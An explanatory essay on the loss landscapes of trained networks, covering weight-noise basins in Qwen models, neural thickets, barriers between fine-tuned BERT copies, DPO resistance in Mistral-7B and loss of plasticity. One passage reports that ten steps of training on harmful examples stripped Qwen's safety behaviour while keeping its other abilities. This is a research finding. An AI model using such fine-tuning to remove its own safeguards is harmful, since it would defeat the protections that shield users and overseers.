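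Gordon and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion. They describe text as a mixture of modes, which are patterns linking kinds of context to kinds of continuation. A token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes that apply to it. If the model hasn't learned a mode, its response to that mode is close to zero, so tokens that differ only in that mode have similar susceptibilities. A researcher would have to know about the mode from another source to notice that the model lacks it. Gordon and colleagues point out that the modes can't be observed directly, because calculating them would require the true next-token probabilities.

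A weak response to small changes in the weights is also ambiguous, because it may reflect missing structure, randomness, or a nearly certain prediction. The token's loss distinguishes a nearly certain prediction from missing structure, but it doesn't distinguish missing structure from randomness.

Researchers can track a pattern they already know about. Gordon and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by George Wang and others, susceptibilities to patterns such as repeated sequences were small at the start of training and grew quickly as the model developed. A weak response to repeated sequences early in training therefore probably means that the structure is absent. Researchers can conclude this only because they can compare the weak response with the strong one in later versions of the model.

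A larger model could play the same role for a finished one. If it separates two groups of tokens that a smaller model lumps together, and predicts one of those groups much better, the smaller model is probably missing the distinction between them. Gordon and colleagues made the opposite comparison and found that the clusters from Pythia-14M stayed fairly well separated in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The method found only 241 to 358 clusters in the larger models, possibly because sampling is harder with more weights, so starting from them may be difficult at present.

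Patterning has a similar limitation. Its formula relies on measured responses, so it can't be used to choose data for a structure that no component responds to yet. Someone would have to guess the missing pattern, add examples of it, and check whether a new response appears. For the network that classified every Spanish review as negative, one could add Spanish reviews to the training data. If positive and negative Spanish reviews still produced the same susceptibilities, the network would probably not have learned to tell them apart.

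## What does it take to move a trained network, and what does that show?

Small changes to a trained network's weights show what its predictions depend on, and larger changes test how much a learned behaviour can withstand. Researchers have moved the weights in random directions, in a straight line towards another trained network, and by further training. The direction matters a great deal, since a behaviour can persist after a long random move but disappear after ten training steps.

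### Basins in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added noise to every weight of several chat models. They changed the weights from θ to θ + αδ, where δ is a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and α sets the size of the noise. They then tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety (refusing harmful requests).

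Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, kept its scores of 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 in general knowledge up to α = 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.74 at α = 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call a stable region with steep edges like this a basin. The version with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, and the one with 32 billion had basins nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's. The absolute widths are uncertain because Chen and colleagues report that safety survives noise of 0.01 in over 90% of directions, but their raw scores show it constant only up to 0.001.

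The flat floor is partly due to how answers are scored. If noise lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still picks the right answer and its score doesn't change. When Chen and colleagues used a score based on likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth. They argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because inside the basin the model often words its solution differently and still gets the right answer. This suggests that the skill doesn't depend on one exact chain of words, but we can't infer much from it about how the model stores the skill.

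Random noise also barely tests the sharp directions. With 7 billion weights and α = 0.001, the whole move has a length of about 84, but it shifts the weights only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction and moved the weights along it by the same distances as the random moves. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

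Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to a later official version of the same model, the landscape looked much as it did in random directions. Fine-tuning on general instructions gave a narrower basin. After ten steps of training on harmful examples, the model lost its safety behaviour but largely kept its other abilities. Under random noise, Qwen's safety basin was as wide as its basin for general knowledge, so tolerance to noise was a poor guide to how easily training could remove the safety behaviour.

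Basin width also depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights while adding noise to the weights at each step. Its loss fell more slowly than in ordinary training at first, but gradually caught up. The finished model tolerated more noise and lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning. Two models could therefore have learned much the same things but have basins of different widths.

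Chen and colleagues also prove that a wide basin limits how much any fine-tuning can lower a model's average score under noise, but the guarantee is very loose. For noise of 0.003 and an average score of 0.9, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 after a move of length 0.0038. A single training step that changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 has a length of 0.84.

### Specialists near the pretrained weights

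If most random changes leave a large model's abilities intact, one might expect its neighbours in weight space to be near-copies of it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that many neighbours are better than the original at particular tasks. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = probability that a random change raises the score by at least m

With noise of 0.005, this density rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They also ranked 500 perturbed models on each of seven tasks and calculated

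D = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on different tasks

D is 0 if the same models do best on every task and 1 if their rankings on different tasks are unrelated. D also rose with model size, which suggests that the improved neighbours are mostly specialists. Gan and Isola call such a neighbourhood a thicket.

Broad tolerance and dense specialists can coexist because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Suppose a random change corrects 30 of 1,000 algebra answers and spoils 30 of 1,000 chemistry answers. The average score stays the same. Similarly, the loss over all the pretraining text can be flat at a point where the loss on each separate task slopes.

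The two sets of measurements don't fully agree. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's coding score roughly halved at noise of 0.005, the level at which Gan and Isola measured density. The two studies used different tests, which may explain the mismatch, as may the uncertainty about the noise scale in the basin study.

A much smaller experiment links the specialists to the training data. Gan and Isola trained a network to predict the next value of a curve. When they trained it on waves, lines and several other shapes, its neighbours continued a test line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. When they trained it on lines alone, the network was already almost perfect and its neighbours hardly varied. Small changes to an untrained network barely affected its predictions. At least in this case, the neighbours varied because the network had learned a variety of shapes.

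To use the specialists in language models, Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 perturbed copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, though those methods gave only one answer per question in the main comparison. For a 3-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems, 12.3 percentage points of the final 86.7% accuracy came from problems the original model had got wrong. Another 19.0 points came from problems it had solved but answered in the wrong format, so some of the specialists evidently improved the format of the answers.

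Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others by adding a random number to each token's logit at every step. Then they selected the best copies and let them vote, as before. They also tried a plain vote over answers that the original model sampled at random, with no selection. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the accuracies on Countdown (a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target) and a set of competition mathematics problems were:

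| Method | Countdown | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Best of 5,000 copies with changed weights, voting | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random token preferences, voting | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Plain vote | 92.1% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain on these tasks therefore does not require specialists in weight space. Selection still helped weaker models, whose random answers were wrong too often for a plain vote to work well.

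These results don't refute the claim about density, which concerns single perturbed models before any vote. But a random preference for certain tokens could also help with one task's answer format and hurt with another's, so the specialists may not differ much in knowledge. Measuring δ(m) and D for random token preferences would show whether changing the weights adds anything beyond such preferences.

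Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity by arguing that a small change in the weights mainly shifts the logits in proportion to the change. This approximation reproduced 89.7% of the token choices that changed at noise of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006, so the explanation is much weaker at the noise level where Gan and Isola measured density. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights. After mixed results from searches around Qwen2.5-7B, Lžičař points out in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* that specialists may be hard to find even if they are dense.

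### Barriers between trained networks

A second way to study a trained network is to move its weights in a straight line towards those of another network trained on the same task. If the loss rises on the way, there is a barrier between them. Its height is

barrier = max over t of [L(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) − tL(θ₁) − (1 − t)L(θ₂)]

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the last two terms allows for any difference in loss between the two ends.

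Two networks can compute the same function even when a loss barrier lies between them. In the two-weight network with s = 1, the settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both multiply their input by 1. Halfway between them, at (5.05, 5.05), the network multiplies its input by 25.5 and the loss is about 300. The curve ab = 1 also joins the two settings, and the loss is zero everywhere along it.

In larger networks, the order of the hidden units can create a false barrier. Take a network with two ReLU units whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are both 1. One unit passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed, so the network outputs the absolute value of its input. A second network with incoming weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function. If we average the two networks' weights, both incoming weights become zero, and the output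 is zero for every input. Swapping the second network's units makes it identical to the first, so the barrier vanishes. Researchers therefore try to match the units of two networks before measuring the barrier between them.

### Do barriers separate different rules?

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for barriers between copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights, so their hidden units began in the same order and false barriers are less likely. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

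These copies came from an earlier study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which found that they performed alike on ordinary test sentences but very differently on some trick pairs. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog" use the same words, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 5% to 55%. A copy that accepts any sentence made of the same words would get them all wrong.

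Juneja and colleagues found no large barriers between copies that did well on the trick pairs, or between copies that did badly. But lines from a good copy to a bad one crossed large barriers, even in the loss on ordinary sentences. The researchers grouped the copies by convexity gap, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two copies. For example, if the loss along a line goes 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3, 0.5, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.15 because the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.45 in the middle. The resulting groups predicted accuracy on the trick pairs much better than sharpness did.

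The copies on both sides of the barrier tended to rely on shortcuts. One group mostly ignored grammar, while the other used it but tended to accept any complete phrase from the first sentence, as if "It rains" followed from "If it rains, we will stay." Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also performed somewhat differently on ordinary sentences, so the barriers may partly reflect how well the copies had learned the task.

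A copy's position within its group also mattered. Averaging the weights of two copies that relied on matching words lowered the loss on the trick pairs, so their basin contained better solutions than training had found. In the related task of recognising duplicate questions, copies near the middle of a group moved deeper into it as training continued, while some near the edge crossed into the larger group. Measuring barriers early in training might therefore help predict which rule a network will eventually use.

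In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled the rules more directly. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that indicated the correct class. Classifiers trained on these images relied on the box, while classifiers trained without it had to recognise the object. They confirmed this by moving the box at random, which reduced the performance of only the classifiers trained with it. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected.

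Straight lines between the two kinds of classifier crossed barriers, even after Lubana and colleagues matched up the units. But they easily found curved paths with low loss. They used

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where training chooses the middle point θ₁₂ to keep the loss low along the path. A network could therefore move from one rule to the other without any sign of the change in its loss. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network relying on a misleading cue, and they relate this to the fact that fine-tuned networks often have no barrier between them and their starting point.

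A straight path without a barrier is weak evidence that two networks use the same rule. Suppose a network adds w₁ times a signal for an object's shape to w₂ times a signal for its background, and the two signals are always equal in the training data. Then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every setting on the line between them fit the training data perfectly. The training loss has no barrier along this line, even though the network at (1, 0) uses only shape and the one at (0, 1) uses only background, so changing the background would affect them differently. A barrier that remains after matching up the units is better evidence of different rules, though other symmetries can still create barriers between networks that use the same rule.

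In grokking, one network seems to contain two algorithms. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* points out that in modular addition, the circuit for the general rule starts forming near the beginning of training, while memorisation still determines most of the output. The post concludes that a network can build both algorithms while descending what looks like a single basin.

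A commenter replied that the network passes through dozens of basins, because all points in a basin must implement the same algorithm, including its internal steps. If basins are defined this way, you can't tell from the loss where one ends and another begins. Another commenter questioned a proof by Lubana and colleagues that low-loss paths connect networks with different rules, and concluded that the proof requires a layer with two hidden units per training example, or 100,000 units for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The curved paths that Lubana and colleagues found in practice don't depend on this proof.

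### Preference training in Mistral-7B

Further training tests resistance more directly than noise or straight lines do. Pollanen, who calls a model's resistance to being reorganised "viscosity", trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. He treats a setting called β as the strength of this training, but later suggests that a high β may hold the model close to its starting point, so "strength" is only a loose description.

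Pollanen measured logical ability with three problems. The margin on each is the log probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so it is positive when the model favours the right answer. After 200 steps at β = 0.01, Mistral-7B had an average margin of +0.29 over five random seeds. When 200 steps at β = 0.02 came before those steps, the average was −0.12. He calls this hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on the path as well as the final setting, and compares it to metal that hardens as it is worked.

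A paired t-test on the five seeds gave p = 0.032, and a rank test gave p = 0.0625. The latter is the lowest value possible with five pairs, and it means that every seed changed in the same direction. The small number of problems is a bigger concern. In another run at β = 0.01, the margins on the three problems were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so one easy problem made the average positive. The paper also has a single author, and a larger study by another group would make the result more credible.

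The most serious problem is that the second path had twice as many training steps. Pollanen does not report a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so extra training alone could explain the lower margin. The experiment shows that the two procedures give different results, but not that exposure to the higher β caused the difference.

Damage that lasts for 200 steps may still be reversible, even if the higher β caused it. Suppose the first stage moves the weights along a flat direction, and each later step undoes 0.1% of the remaining movement. After 200 steps, 82% of the original movement remains, but after 5,000 steps less than 1% does. Continuing to train at β = 0.01 would show whether the gap closes.

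LLaMA-2-7B seemed harder to move. In a separate test, its logic margin stayed negative at three values of β and three learning rates, the highest 20 times the lowest. Pollanen calls its logic frozen. But if the preference data had little to do with logic, training on it would barely push the model towards better logic at any reasonable learning rate. Training the model on logic problems would be a fairer test.

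### Which layers resist?

Early layers often seem to resist fine-tuning more than later ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much the internal representations of 15 models changed across 240 fine-tuning runs. In 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods, the change increased towards the output.

This could happen simply because later layers take bigger steps. To check, Billa rescaled each training step so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion:

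‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

The pattern persisted in 10 of 12 tests on small models that run each layer's attention and MLP parts one after the other, but it clearly persisted in only 2 of 8 tests on small models that run them in parallel. With ordinary next-token training, for example, the increase per unit of depth rose from 0.51 to 0.61 in GPT-2 but fell from 0.13 to zero in Pythia-160M. The difference between the two designs was smaller in models with more than a billion weights.

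In some models, early layers appear to resist change only because they take smaller steps. Where the pattern remains after accounting for step size, it still may not mean that early weights are hard to change. A layer's representation depends on all the layers before it, so small changes can add up on the way to the output even if every layer responds equally.

### Structure, data or damage

A behaviour might resist retraining because much else in the network depends on it, but shared structure doesn't always resist. In the two-weight network, the output responds to errors about 50 times more strongly at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so if the target changes, the output starts to change that much faster at the sharper solution, as long as the steps are small. The sharp directions of large networks seem to store widely shared features, so these could be among the quickest to change. Training examples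 that rely on these features protect them, but if the new data contain no such examples, nothing opposes the change. This might explain why Qwen's safety behaviour collapsed so fast during training on harmful examples.

The amount of earlier training can produce resistance even without any deep structure. Some researchers use the word "elasticity" for a model's tendency to resist fine-tuning or return to its earlier behaviour afterwards, and one obvious explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. Consider a model with a single adjustable number z, which gives answer A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise gives answer B. Train it on A by gradient descent, starting from a probability of 0.5, and then switch the right answer to B:

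| Probability of A before the switch | Training time needed to reach it | Time to return to 0.5 after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 5.6 |
| 0.9999 | 10,007 | 10.2 |

Training almost 100 times as long nearly doubles the resistance, although the model has only one number to learn. Tests that use resistance as a sign of structure should therefore compare behaviours that the model has been trained on equally often and predicts with equal confidence. The example also suggests that resistance can grow much more slowly than the amount of data.

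Earlier training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity. Pollanen cites a 2024 paper by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues on this effect in networks that learn one task after another, and suggests that his results may be related. The two-weight network shows how it could happen. Starting from a = b = 0.5, the network takes 0.55 units of time to get halfway to a target of s = 1. If it first trains for about 500 units on a target of zero, its weights shrink until ab is 0.001. Getting halfway to s = 1 then takes 3.45 units, about six times as long. Apart from an output near zero, the network has learned nothing that conflicts with the new target, but its weights are now so small that its output barely responds to errors.

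Too much curvature can have a similar effect. A learning rate of 0.1 works well at (1, 1) but makes training unstable at (10, 0.1). Someone who used it in both cases might conclude that the sharper network had lost its ability to learn, when it only needed smaller steps. Loss of plasticity can therefore come from a response that is too weak, or from one too strong for the learning rate. Measuring the curvature and trying several learning rates would help distinguish these two causes.

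Long pretraining might also cause this kind of damage. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which suggests that language models pretrained for too long become harder to fine-tune because they are less robust to noise in their weights. However, the basin of Chen and colleagues' own small GPT-2 model kept widening throughout pretraining, which seems to be evidence against this. One small model can't settle the question, and a fair comparison would apply the same noise and scoring to both sets of models.

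To tell whether training has damaged a network's ability to learn or only made one behaviour hard to change, one can train that network and a fresh one on an unrelated task, using the best learning rate for each. If the trained network learns much more slowly, its ability to learn is probably damaged. If it learns normally but the old behaviour is still hard to change, the difficulty is specific to that behaviour. One can then retrain the behaviour with and without examples of other skills that may depend on it. If it changes easily without those examples but not with them, shared structure is a likely explanation. If it is equally hard to change in both cases, the amount of earlier training may be enough to explain the difficulty.
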